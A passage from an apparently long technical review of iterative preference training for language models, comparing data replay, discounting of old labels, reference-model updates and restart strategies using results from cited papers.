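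*Self-Rewarding Language Models*, an earlier method in which the model judges its own answers, appears to follow the same rule. Pang and colleagues call their procedure a simpler version of it and list three differences, none of which concerns which rounds' pairs to use: Self-Rewarding creates new prompts each round, needs a model to judge the answers, and uses the standard DPO loss.

*AIPO* (2024) also supports using fresh pairs. With the total amount of data held constant, spreading it over more rounds gave better results and more stable training than fewer, larger rounds. The suggested reason is that each new round updates both the model that generates the pairs and the reference model, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The extra rounds also made answers much longer, which may have inflated the scores. Like the experiment with doubled data, this one tested when to collect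 pairs, not what to do with them afterwards.

Most of these pipelines label pairs automatically, by checking an answer or running a reward model, so replacing a batch takes only computing time. A team that pays people for every comparison loses much more when it discards a batch, and the latest-only rule being common in research isn't enough reason for that team to adopt it.

A middle course is to keep the old prompts and replace only the answers. Pang and colleagues did this with the same maths problems in every round. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) describes several variants. With a large collection of prompts, the team used a different part in each round, about 160,000 prompts. With a smaller collection, it used all the prompts every time. In another variant, it mixed new prompts with the original ones and collected new solutions. Reusing prompts keeps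 topics from disappearing from the data, and the new answers still match the current policy. The disappearance of a topic may have caused Llama 2's loss of rhyming ability.

Some recent papers describe their training too briefly to classify. *DRIFT* (2025), which learns from signs of user dissatisfaction, starts each round from the previous checkpoint and trains for one pass to limit overfitting. It adds newly created pairs each round, but the training description doesn't specify whether it keeps the earlier ones.

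### When a label depends on the opponent

INPO and SPPO are iterative methods that treat alignment as a game between two policies. They are designed to find a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time, after allowing for the KL penalty. They don't assume that a single reward explains all preferences, so they allow for cycles in which answer A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

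In these games, an answer's value depends on how often it beats the current policy's answers. Nan and colleagues describe SPPO as updating the policy according to these win rates, and INPO as reaching a similar update from pairs without estimating each answer's win rate. INPO draws new samples from its current policy in every round.

This is a reason to use fresh data that is specific to Nash methods. Suppose an answer beats 70% of what the first policy writes. After two rounds of improvement, the same answer might beat only 40% of the policy's answers. The judges' verdict on any particular pair still holds, but 70% is no longer the right target, so a team that stored only the win rates would be training on outdated numbers.

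Old answers can still be useful if the team scores them again. Nan and colleagues propose ENPO, a method whose loss covers pairs from all earlier rounds. The loss averages over the pairs within each round and then adds up the rounds, so a large batch has no more influence than a small one. ENPO re-estimates every stored answer's win rate against the current policy. With a model as the judge, this takes only computing time, but human judges would have to make new comparisons in every round.

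Their reason for moving beyond INPO is exploration. They construct a game in which INPO, sampling $n$ pairs per round, makes no real progress for $T$ rounds with probability at least $1-\delta$ as long as

$$4n(T+1)\;\le\;\delta\,e^{1/(4\beta)}$$

With $\beta=0.01$ and $\delta=0.5$, the result allows for about 9 billion pairs without progress. With $\beta=0.1$ it allows for only one or two, so it matters only when the KL penalty is weak. It also relies on a purpose-built worst case, and real language models may be far from it. A practical version of the paper's method did better than the existing methods tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but it also changes how the policy explores, so the improvement is not evidence about the value of old pairs.

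### Keeping the previous round as well

A team can also use pairs from a short window of recent rounds, a compromise between using every round and using only the latest. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) did this with their method SPIN in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, although their formal algorithm doesn't include the window.

SPIN needs no preference labels. The preferred answer in each pair comes from a fixed fine-tuning dataset, and the rejected answer is the model's own answer to the same prompt. The published algorithm takes rejected answers only from the latest policy, but the experiments also included those from the previous round and discarded older ones. The first round therefore had 50,000 pairs, and each of the next three had 100,000.

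Over the four rounds, the average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The second round both added older pairs and doubled the dataset, so these results can't show whether the older pairs helped.

In *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) noticed that the released SPIN code takes rejected answers equally from the two previous policies, and tested whether this matters. They trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with their own variant of SPIN, which also keeps the policy slightly closer to the starting model. One run took rejected answers only from the latest policy, and the other took half from each of the last two. Both runs used the same amount of data, with 50,000 pairs in the first round and 100,000 in each later one. The table shows the average over the same six kinds of test.

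| Round | Latest policy only | Last two policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.63 | 46.65 |
| 2 | 46.57 | 47.19 |
| 3 | 46.69 | 47.60 |

The model hardly improved after the first round when trained only on the latest policy's answers, but it gained about one point when trained on a mixture of older and newer answers. This is the best evidence that some older data can help DPO-style training even when it replaces newer data.

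But the effect is small, and more than half of the third-round difference comes from one test, GSM8K, where the scores were 21.23 and 18.12. In the first round there is only one earlier policy to draw on, so the two runs should have differed only by chance, but their GSM8K scores were still 1.1 points apart. The third-round gap of 3.1 points is larger, but a few repeated runs would make it much more convincing.

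One possible explanation is that a policy trained only to avoid its predecessor's answers may return to an older fault, while training on the old rejected answers as well continues to penalise that fault. StarCraft agents play against past versions of themselves for a similar reason. The comparison fits better here than it did for Llama 2, because here the policy learns to move away from the old answers rather than copy them.

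The SPIN result may not carry over to ordinary preference pairs. SPIN takes its preferred answers from the same dataset in every round, so only the rejected answer in an old pair comes from an earlier model. In an ordinary old pair, the preferred answer also comes from an earlier, weaker model, and DPO still favours it over the rejected one.

Alami and colleagues also tried drawing rejected answers equally from all previous policies. With this change, their variant of SPIN did slightly better on a conversation benchmark in writing, humanities and science, and slightly worse in reasoning. They consider this a reasonable alternative from the third round on, when it first differs from using only the two most recent policies.

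A team can also pool individual answers from different rounds before forming pairs. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) compared sampling every solution from the current model with taking 20 from the current model and 10 from the previous round's model, and concluded that the diversity of the answers matters. Pooling allows an old answer to be paired as the rejected one against a better new answer, which avoids promoting answers that won in earlier rounds but are now outdated.

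### DICE: replaying the original comparisons

DICE, the method in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, replays older data because its new labels are unreliable. It starts with a DPO-trained model and uses that model's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, to score the model's own new answers. For each prompt, it samples 16 answers from the policy and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. A length penalty keeps the preferred answers from being systematically longer.

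Such a model can reinforce its own mistakes. The implicit reward matched GPT-4o's choice on 69.8% of 500 pairs of generated answers. A separate reward model trained on the same comparisons matched it on only 62.4%, whereas Zhang and colleagues, using smaller models and a different judge, found the separate model more accurate. DICE counters the errors by drawing a share $\gamma$ of each round's pairs from UltraFeedback, the dataset used for the original DPO training. GPT-4 judged the answers in UltraFeedback, so the replayed labels don't come from people either.

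This setup replays only the first dataset, so the second round uses none of the pairs that the model generated during the first round. Each round always uses 9,600 pairs, so every replayed pair takes the place of a new one.

The table gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score and the Arena-Hard score for a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

| Share of original pairs | Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | Zephyr, Arena-Hard | Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3, Arena-Hard |
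|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.88 | 17.6 | 26.93 | 39.1 |
| 10% | not tested | not tested | 27.55 | 39.1 |
| 25% | 17.87 | 16.1 | 24.78 | 33.3 |
| 50% | 20.71 | 18.4 | 23.59 | 32.2 |
| 75% | 16.90 | 14.9 | 22.57 | 27.4 |
| 100% | 13.40 | 13.0 | 22.50 | 24.5 |

The clearest result is that too much old data lowers performance. Llama 3's Arena-Hard score falls from 39.1 to 32.2 when half the pairs are old and to 24.5 when all are. These differences are far larger than the margins of error, which are about two points.

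The evidence that a little replay helps is much weaker. For Llama 3, a replay share of 10% improved one score by 0.6 points and left the other unchanged. For Zephyr, 50% did best, but 25% did worse than no replay at all. There is no obvious reason for 25% to hurt when 50% helps, so chance probably explains part of this pattern. On Arena-Hard, the margins of error for 0% and 50% overlap.

Replay may matter more in later rounds. After the first round, Zephyr's AlpacaEval 2 score was almost the same without replay (18.88) as with a replay share of 50% (19.03). With replay, the score rose to 20.71 in the second round. Without replay, it seems not to have improved, because the ablation table still lists 18.88 and appears to report the better of two rounds for each setting. The table's score for original pairs alone, 13.40, is also from the first round. A lack of improvement without replay would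 fit the idea that errors in self-labelling build up from round to round.

Even with replay, scores fell in a third round, from 20.71 to 14.02 for Zephyr and from 27.55 to 20.61 for Llama 3. The DICE paper suggests that reusing the same prompts every round may be partly responsible, and recommends changing them between rounds.

The best share of original data differed between the two models, which DICE attributes to Llama 3 writing better answers and so needing less help from that data. If so, the right amount of replay depends on the quality of the new pairs, and a team can't simply copy a figure from another experiment. The case for replay in DICE also depends on old labels being better than new ones. When people label every round with equal care, that advantage disappears, and the remaining reasons to keep old pairs are coverage and protection against the return of old faults.

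### The missing comparison

A direct test would not need to be large. With three rounds of 20,000 pairs, a team could train the third-round policy in four ways, each time from the same weights and with the same reference model:

| Training set for the third round | Pairs | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Newest batch | 20,000 | The latest-only rule |
| Equal parts of all three batches | 20,000 | The effect of age at a fixed size |
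| All three batches | 60,000 | The value of keeping everything |
| A larger newest batch | 60,000 | The effect of age at a larger size |

The team would also have to control the number of updates, since one pass through 60,000 pairs gives the policy three times as many updates as one pass through 20,000. It would need to run the comparison twice, once starting from the original model and once continuing from the second round's policy. Old pairs should matter less when training continues from the second round's policy, because that policy has already learned from them.

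The experiments by Pang and colleagues, by Alami and colleagues and on DICE each cover part of this table, but under different conditions, and all used automatic labels or preferred answers from a fixed dataset. Llama 3 is the only case here in which people compared new answers in every round and the team then chose which batches to use for DPO. Meta published its choice without results for any alternative.

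## Starting weights, reference model and repeated passes over old pairs

The same data rule can produce very different policies depending on each round's starting weights and reference model. In one simulation by Wolf and colleagues, policies that restarted from the original fine-tuned model improved every round, while policies that used the same rule for sampling comparisons but continued from the previous round's weights never recovered from overoptimisation. The starting weights also determine how many times the final model has trained on the oldest pairs, and the reference model determines how strongly it learns from them each time.

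### Counting the passes

If the team with five batches of 10,000 pairs makes one pass through its chosen data in each round, training on everything collected so far takes 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 pairs, or 150,000 in total. Training on only the newest batch takes 50,000 in total. The starting weights don't change these totals, but they do affect how much of this training the final model has had. If the team restarts each round, the final model has had only the last round's pass, whereas if the team continues from the previous weights, the model has had all five.

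| Start of each round | Training data | Pair passes in five rounds | Final model's passes over a round-one pair | Final model's passes over a round-five pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | All batches | 150,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Restart | Newest batch | 50,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Continue | All batches | 150,000 | 5 | 1 |
| Continue | Newest batch | 50,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Continue | Newest batch plus one fifth replay | 60,000 | about 1.5 on average | 1 |

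If each round starts from the previous round's model and trains on all batches so far, the oldest batch gets a third of all passes and the newest only 7%. A team that keeps old data for balance would therefore train mostly on answers from its weakest models. After ten rounds, the oldest pairs would have had ten passes each, and the total across all pairs would be 550,000 passes.

Restarting on everything and continuing on the newest batch both give a final model that has trained once on every pair, but continuing takes a third of the passes. A restart shuffles all the batches together, while continuing trains on them from oldest to newest, so later training can overwrite what the model learned first. Replay reduces this risk with little repetition, since the average round-one pair gets about one and a half passes instead of five.

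In RLHF these counts apply to the reward model, because the policy trains on its own new answers, but in DPO they apply to the policy.

### How many passes are too many

A model can reduce its loss on a pair by learning what judges like or by memorising which answer won. Memorising gets easier each time the model sees the pair again. Meta limited the Llama 2 reward models to one pass over the data because longer training had led to overfitting, and *Command A* reports a collapse on the second pass. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that one pass gave better results than the longer schedules tested for a reward model built on a 72-billion-parameter language model.

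Others have used more passes without trouble. *RewardBench 2* (2025) calls one pass common practice but lists several projects that got strong results with two or more, and it tests one, two and three. Wolf and colleagues made five passes in every round, but their very small reward models may have been unable to memorise much, or may have needed the extra updates to learn anything from so few comparisons.

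All of these teams repeated the same dataset back to back. Passes a round apart, with new data in between, might do less harm because the model forgets some details of a pair before seeing it again. None of these reports tests this, so restarting a large reward model each round remains the safer choice for a team that accumulates data.

Even less than one pass may be enough. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, each round produced 15,000 to 20,000 pairs, and the team tested the policy every 50 updates. The best version usually came between updates 150 and 600, after training on 4,800 to 19,200 pairs. The team had expected an early peak because the prompts overlapped with those from the earlier fine-tuning. By comparison, Dong and colleagues made two passes per round.

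### How the reference model affects an old pair

DPO doesn't learn equally from every pass. Let $m$ be a pair's margin, the preferred answer's implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ minus the rejected answer's. The DPO loss on the pair then has the gradient

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term gives the direction that favours the preferred answer, and $\sigma(-m)$ scales the update in that direction. When the policy equals the reference model, $m=0$ and the weight is 0.5. Once training has raised the margin $m$ to 2, the weight is 0.12. If the pair returns in a later round with the original reference model, the policy will learn little more from it.

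If the team instead resets the reference model to the current policy, both ratios become 1, the margin returns to zero and the weight goes back up to 0.5. The policy retains the effect of earlier training on the pair, but DPO now gives the pair about four times as much weight as before the reset. With $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 2 means that training has already multiplied the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. Reaching the same margin again multiplies those odds by another $e^{20}$.

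The repetition also makes the policy favor an answer more strongly than the judges did. Suppose 88% of judges prefer one kind of answer to another. DPO with a fixed reference model settles at a margin of about $m=2$, where $\sigma(m)=0.88$, and further passes don't change it on average. If the reference model is reset before each of five rounds, the margin can grow by 2 each round. It would then reach 10 relative to the original model, as if 99.995% of judges had agreed.

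Keeping the original reference model also has a drawback, which *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) describes for models that answer questions about images. If the original model would almost never write the preferred answer, the margin can become very large before the policy has learned enough. Suppose the original model gives the preferred answer a probability of $e^{-200}$ and the rejected one $e^{-100}$, and training raises the preferred answer's probability to $e^{-130}$ but leaves the rejected one's unchanged. With $\beta=0.1$, the margin is 7 and the gradient weight is below 0.001, yet the policy is still $e^{30}$ times more likely to write the rejected answer. Moving the reference model keeps margins moderate, so the policy continues to learn from such pairs.

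New pairs are most likely to have this problem, because later policies write answers that were rare at the start. Resetting the reference model is most likely to cause trouble when training on old pairs. A moving reference model therefore suits a team that trains only on new pairs much better than one that trains on both old and new pairs.

### What several rounds add up to

The effect of a moving reference model has a simple form if each round trains to the exact optimum. Round $k$ then turns the policy $\pi_{k-1}$ into

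$$\pi_k(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_k(x)}\,\pi_{k-1}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z_k(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting each round into the next gives, after $T$ rounds with the same reward,

$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{T r(x,y)/\beta}\;=\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/(\beta/T)}$$

This is the solution to a single round with $\beta$ divided by $T$. Five rounds at $\beta=0.1$ allow as much movement as one round at 0.02. To match one round at 0.1, a team running five rounds would have to set $\beta=0.5$ in each.

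*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves the general result for a method that fine-tunes on weighted samples, and explains why multiple rounds are still useful. Each round draws its samples from a better policy, so good answers that the original model rarely wrote become common enough to learn from. With a single round and a small $\beta$, those answers have to come from the original model's samples. If the original model never writes a good answer, neither approach will find one.

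Whether the extra movement helps depends on how accurate the reward is. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that iterative DPO with a moving reference model gets closer to the optimal policy in every round, but the proof assumes that optimisation is exact and the judge's preferences are correct. When the learned reward is slightly wrong, the same process pushes the policy further and further towards the answers that the reward overrates.

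The evidence on $\beta$ suggests that a few rounds will help but too many will hurt. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a single-round test on two fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters. Weakening the KL constraint generally improved their AlpacaEval 2 scores until the constraint became too weak. A looser constraint may also partly explain why moving the reference model helped so much in Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation test.

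*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* treats the reference model as a tunable setting. A fixed reference keeps every round's policy near the original model, while one updated each round limits only how far the policy moves within that round. In the paper's experiments, updating the reference gave better results on test problems like those in training. The expected downside is weaker performance on other kinds of task.

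### The same data rule with different reference models

The rewards needn't be the same in every round. If round $k$ learns a reward $r_k$, the final policy with a moving reference model is

$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k=1}^{T} r_k(x,y)\Big)$$

The sum includes the rewards from every round, even rounds whose data the team has since discarded. The table shows how much each batch contributes to the final policy after five rounds, assuming for simplicity that training on several equal batches gives the average of the rewards each would give alone.

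| Reference model | Training data | Share from round 1 | Share from round 5 | Effective $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | All batches | 20% | 20% | $\beta$ |
| Original | Newest batch | 0% | 100% | $\beta$ |
| Latest policy | Newest batch | 20% | 20% | $\beta/5$ |
| Latest policy | All batches | 46% | 4% | $\beta/5$ |

In the last row, the round-one batch makes up all of the first round's data, then half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of the data in later rounds. It supplies 2.28 of the five rounds' rewards, while the newest batch supplies 0.2. Accumulating data with a moving reference model therefore gives the oldest comparisons more than ten times the influence of the newest. If the reference model moves but the data is replaced each round, all batches have equal influence, which is what most teams that accumulate data hope for.

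Real training falls short of this ideal in two ways. First, one or two passes don't reach the optimum, so the result also depends on the starting weights, which the table leaves out. In the second row, a policy that continues from the previous weights will still reflect the older batches to some extent. Second, a reward learned from one batch is unreliable on answers that don't occur in it, so the sum in the third row adds up these errors along with the preferences. The shares therefore show the direction of the effect but not its size.

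### Restart, continue or interpolate

Anthropic restarted its policies in every round, and Meta did the same for Llama 2. Restarting limits the damage from a bad round, because that round's policy can affect the next round only through the answers it adds to the data.

Wolf and colleagues tested restarting against two alternatives. Their general rule mixes the weights from which the last round started with those at which it ended:

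$$\theta_k^{\text{start}}=(1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}}+\eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}}$$

The policy always restarts from the fine-tuned model when $\eta=0$ and continues from the last policy when $\eta=1$. Values in between keep part of each round's progress.

Restarting was the most robust. The policies that continued from the previous round's weights overoptimised in the first two rounds, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. By then their answers had lost so much variety that reinforcement learning could do little to improve them. Interpolation improved steadily from round to round but didn't catch up with restarting, and it couldn't recover the runs that had overoptimised most. It did much better with the larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues suspect that with more rounds it could match or beat restarting.

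The starting weights mattered more here than the data rule. All three data rules kept the gold score positive when the policy restarted, even when it moved far from the original model, but sampling from every batch did not keep the score positive when the policy continued from its previous weights. The KL penalty can't explain this, because it took only 0.02 points of reward from a policy 200 nats from its reference model.

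But the test put continued policies at a disadvantage. Each round had 6,000 reinforcement learning steps, enough to overoptimise badly in the first round. By the end, a continued policy had trained for 24,000 steps, while a restarted one had trained for only 6,000. Wolf and colleagues note that early stopping is important for teams that don't restart. Their result shows that continuing from a badly overoptimised policy is a bad idea, but it is much less informative about continuing from a good one.

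Dong and colleagues, by contrast, saw no loss of performance when they continued from the last policy's weights. They probably trained on each new batch in its own round, and they kept the original fine-tuned model as the reference throughout.

With the original reference model, margins don't return to zero between rounds. Anything the policy has already learned about a new pair counts towards its margin, so the update is smaller. This prevents the double counting that a reset causes. If training reached the exact optimum, though, this combination would produce a policy that reflects only the newest batch. The lack of a regression suggests that two passes at a low learning rate don't get close enough to that optimum to erase earlier rounds, at least over three rounds with the same reward model as the judge.

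In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence of what the weights carry forward. They gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, then ran repeated cycles of DPO. In each cycle, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, so the data always favoured the latest model's habits. Each cycle used its starting model as the reference model.

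The trait often grew stronger over the cycles when each one continued from the last, and in some runs it reached an extreme. Restarting each cycle from the original model mostly kept the trait the same or weakened it. With restarts, the trait grew only when a constant learning rate was combined with a large dataset, and it stopped growing after the second cycle. The restarted runs also trained on the latest model's answers, so the data alone was usually not enough to amplify the trait.

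The sum of rewards predicts this, because a restarted model gets one round's push in favour of the trait, while a continued model adds each round's push to all the earlier ones. Real judges don't automatically prefer the latest model's answers, but if they slightly overrate a habit such as flattery or length in every round, a team that continues with a moving reference model should expect that habit to grow. Roe and colleagues changed the starting weights and the reference model together, so their experiment can't show which matters more.

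### Splitting a fixed dataset into steps

In *sDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested a moving reference model without collecting new pairs. Their stepwise DPO splits existing preference data into parts and trains on one part at a time. The model from each step becomes both the starting point and the reference model for the next. This is the same as continuing to train on the newest batch, except that the batches come from different public datasets instead of successive policies.

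They trained SOLAR, a 10.7-billion-parameter model, first on about 12,000 pairs from OpenOrca and then on about 60,000 from UltraFeedback. Its average on four tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 69.51 to 74.31, compared with 72.67 for ordinary DPO on all the pairs at once. Most of the difference came from TruthfulQA, where stepwise training scored 72.45 and ordinary DPO scored 67.90. Stepwise training was slightly worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding in which the model has to write answers, it scored 68.83, compared with 61.02 for ordinary DPO.

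Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to the reference model. In their account, DPO trains the policy to prefer the better answer more strongly than the reference model does, so an already aligned reference model requires a stronger preference. But when they split the same pairs at random, the reference model still changed between steps and the average was only 72.56, no better than ordinary DPO, which doesn't fit this explanation. A random split also loosens the KL constraint just as much, so the looser constraint can't explain the gain either.

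The benefit seems to come from the order of the data. Kim and colleagues put the easier dataset first, judging difficulty by how often the starting model ranked the pairs correctly. They didn't try the reverse order, so the benefit could also come from finishing on UltraFeedback or from keeping the two datasets apart. This is mildly encouraging for a team with successive rounds, because its batches already tend to run from easy to hard as prompts get more complex and answers get closer in quality.

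The same experiment shows what happens when a reference model has already trained on the pairs. Kim and colleagues measured how much more likely each model was to write the preferred answer than the rejected one, as an average log-ratio over the UltraFeedback pairs:

- **Starting model:** −38.60
- **After the first step, on OpenOrca only:** −25.10
- **After the second step, on UltraFeedback itself:** +84.35

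The first step improved the ratio by 13.5 on pairs the model had never trained on. The second improved it by another 109, which Kim and colleagues consider a likely sign of overfitting. If a later round reused the same pairs with the second-step model as the reference, DPO would push the ratio above 84, even though the model already overwhelmingly prefers the right answers. With the first-step model as the reference and $\beta=0.1$, the average margin would already be about 11, and the pairs would have almost no further effect.

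Kim and colleagues also considered updating the reference model while restarting the policy from the original weights. The loss started much higher because the policy had less training than its reference model, and they chose to continue from the latest weights for stability. They report only loss curves for the restarted variant, so we don't know whether it produces a worse model.

### Merging past policies into the reference model

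A reference model that always follows the latest policy also inherits its mistakes. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) try to limit this by averaging the weights of all the policies so far to make each new reference model, in proportions learned from the preference data. An extra loss term keeps these proportions from concentrating on a single policy.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, starting from 12,000 examples in Anthropic's public helpfulness data. After each round, the current policy generated new answers, a reward model labelled which ones were better, and the researchers reversed a random share of the labels to imitate noisy judges. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred the policy's answers to those of the fine-tuned starting model. The first round is the same for both methods.

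| Labels reversed | Round 1 | Round 2, latest policy as reference | Round 3, latest policy as reference | Round 2, merged reference | Round 3, merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 46.4 |

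Ordinary iterative DPO kept improving for three rounds when the labels were clean. With 10% of the labels reversed, it peaked in the second round and then got worse, while the version with the merged reference model kept improving. Real human labels are at least this noisy, so a team that updates its reference model every round has reason to watch for the same decline. When most labels were wrong, both methods got worse each round, because neither can recover a preference that the data contradict.

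Fu and Xue attribute the results to accumulated noise, but merging also added 6.9 points in the third round without artificial noise, so it must do something else as well. It may limit how far the policy moves. If averaging weights roughly averages log-probabilities, a plain average that includes the starting model brings the total push after three rounds to $1+\frac12+\frac13\approx1.8$ times that of a single round, compared with 3 times when the reference model is always the latest policy. Merging would then partly keep $\beta$ from shrinking so fast.

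A plain average did worse than learned proportions. With 10% of labels reversed, it scored 63.7 in the third round, about four points above ordinary iterative DPO but nearly five below the full method. rDPO, a single-round method designed for noisy labels, scored 65.9 without merging, so handling the noise directly may bring much of the same benefit.

Dong and colleagues kept the starting model as the reference throughout. Fu and Xue didn't compare merging with this approach, which would constrain the policy more but wouldn't require the team to store every past policy or learn how to combine them.

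## When old comparisons mislead

A stored comparison can go out of date in three ways. People may have changed their minds about which answer is better, users may no longer send prompts like the one in the comparison, and the policy may no longer write answers like the two being compared. An old prompt or answer makes a comparison less useful, but an outdated label trains the model towards something people no longer want. The simulated rounds described earlier leave out the harm from outdated labels.

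A team can fix each problem separately. It can correct a label by having someone judge the same pair again, adjust the mix of prompts to match current use, or sample new answers to the old prompts. Discarding the comparison removes all three problems but also loses whatever is still valid in it.

### How reversed labels average out

Suppose a team's first guidelines favour detailed answers, and judges choose the longer answer in 80% of 10,000 pairs. The team then decides its model has become too wordy and rewrites the guidelines. In the second round, judges choose the shorter answer in 80% of another 10,000 pairs. If the answers differ only in length, the reward model learns a score gap between the longer and shorter answer equal to the log-odds that the longer one wins. Training on the first batch alone gives a gap of $\log(0.8/0.2)=+1.39$, and training on the second gives $-1.39$. Training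 on both gives zero, so the reward model ignores length, which the team didn't want in either round.

The table follows the gap over five rounds, assuming that the new guidelines stay in force from the second round on.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All batches | +1.39 | 0 | −0.41 | −0.62 | −0.75 |
| All batches, weights halved each round | +1.39 | −0.41 | −0.92 | −1.15 | −1.27 |
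| Newest batch | +1.39 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.39 |

After four rounds under the new guidelines, weighting all batches equally still leaves the preference for short answers only about half as strong as it should be.

Ordinary disagreement between judges does much less damage. In the three-annotator experiment by Nie and colleagues, a reward model trained on all the labels, including contradictory ones, agreed with 70.6% of unanimous test labels, almost as many as the one trained only on unanimous pairs. When judges working at the same time disagree, averaging their labels gives the majority view, which is usually what the team wants. If the standard has changed, though, averaging the old and new labels gives a compromise that may suit nobody.

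Some apparent reversals in judges' preferences don't need correcting. Judges may prefer an answer with one emoji when the first model never uses them, then prefer fewer emojis when a later model uses five in every answer. Both sets of labels fit a stable preference for about one emoji, and a reward model needs both to learn it. If the first set were discarded, the reward model would learn that fewer emojis are always better.

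A team can check whether the standard has changed by asking its current annotators to judge a random sample of old pairs. It can then compare how often they agree with the old labels to how often two current annotators agree with each other on the same pairs. With 400 pairs and about 75% agreement, each figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so it would be easy to detect if agreement with the old labels were ten points lower.

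### Discounting old labels

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt DPO to preferences that drift. They assume that each pair has a date and that current preferences are the ones that count. Their method, NS-DPO, applies the down-weighting by age described earlier to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma(m_i)$$

Here $t_i$ is the time step when the judge labelled pair $i$, $T$ is the current step, and $m_i$ is the pair's margin, as before. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.95$, a pair loses half its weight about every 13 or 14 steps.

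Son and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs spread over 100 time steps. One reward model labelled the pairs before a certain step, and a second labelled the rest. They measured how often the trained policy's implicit reward agreed with the second reward model on new pairs. The table shows how far discounting shifts the balance towards the second reward model's labels.

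| Labels change at step | Share of pairs with new labels | Share of weight at $\gamma=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

When the change came late and the two reward models disagreed on almost every pair, ordinary DPO mostly learned the old preferences, and NS-DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate. NS-DPO also did better when preferences changed gradually. It led by more than ten points in a test where the labels moved from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety. In another test, opinions on global issues drifted from those of people in the US to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO reached more than 60% accuracy, and ordinary DPO about 55%.

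If each preference pair included its date, a model could in principle learn a separate standard for each period. Son and colleagues tried this by adding the time step to every prompt, but it made little difference.

Discounting also did no measurable harm when preferences were stable, even though at $\gamma=0.95$ the 10,000 pairs carry only about as much statistical information as 3,900 equally weighted ones. This fits Anthropic's finding that adding more comparisons of the same kind improves results slowly. Discounting could do more harm when the old data contain rare but important topics, and that harm might not show up in overall accuracy.

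The simulated changes were also extreme. On UltraFeedback, discounting helped only when the two reward models disagreed on more than 70% of the training pairs. A new rule about emojis or answer length would reverse far fewer labels. Accuracy on fixed pairs is also an indirect measure, and Son and colleagues didn't test whether people preferred the answers from policies trained with discounting.

The right discount depends on how fast preferences change. Son and colleagues' theoretical analysis sets $\gamma=1-\sqrt{B/(dT)}$, where $B$ is an upper limit on the total change in preferences and $d$ is the number of features that preferences depend on. If preferences drift four times as much, older data should be discounted twice as fast. With drift, the bound on the policy's error shrinks with $n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ pairs, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ in standard results for stable preferences, so halving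 the bound takes 16 times as many pairs instead of four. A team usually won't know $B$, but it will know when it rewrote its guidelines, which is probably when preferences shifted.

When the date of a preference change is known, discarding all earlier comparisons can work as well as discounting them. In a small synthetic test, preferences changed over the middle third of 100 steps and were stable for the last third. Training on only the last 33 steps eventually matched the accuracy of discounting, but learning was slower. Longer windows did worse because they included conflicting labels, while a ten-step window reached about the same accuracy but slowed training further. Discounting stayed above 80% accuracy for every $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97, so it is the safer choice when the date of the change is unknown.

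### When only some preferences change

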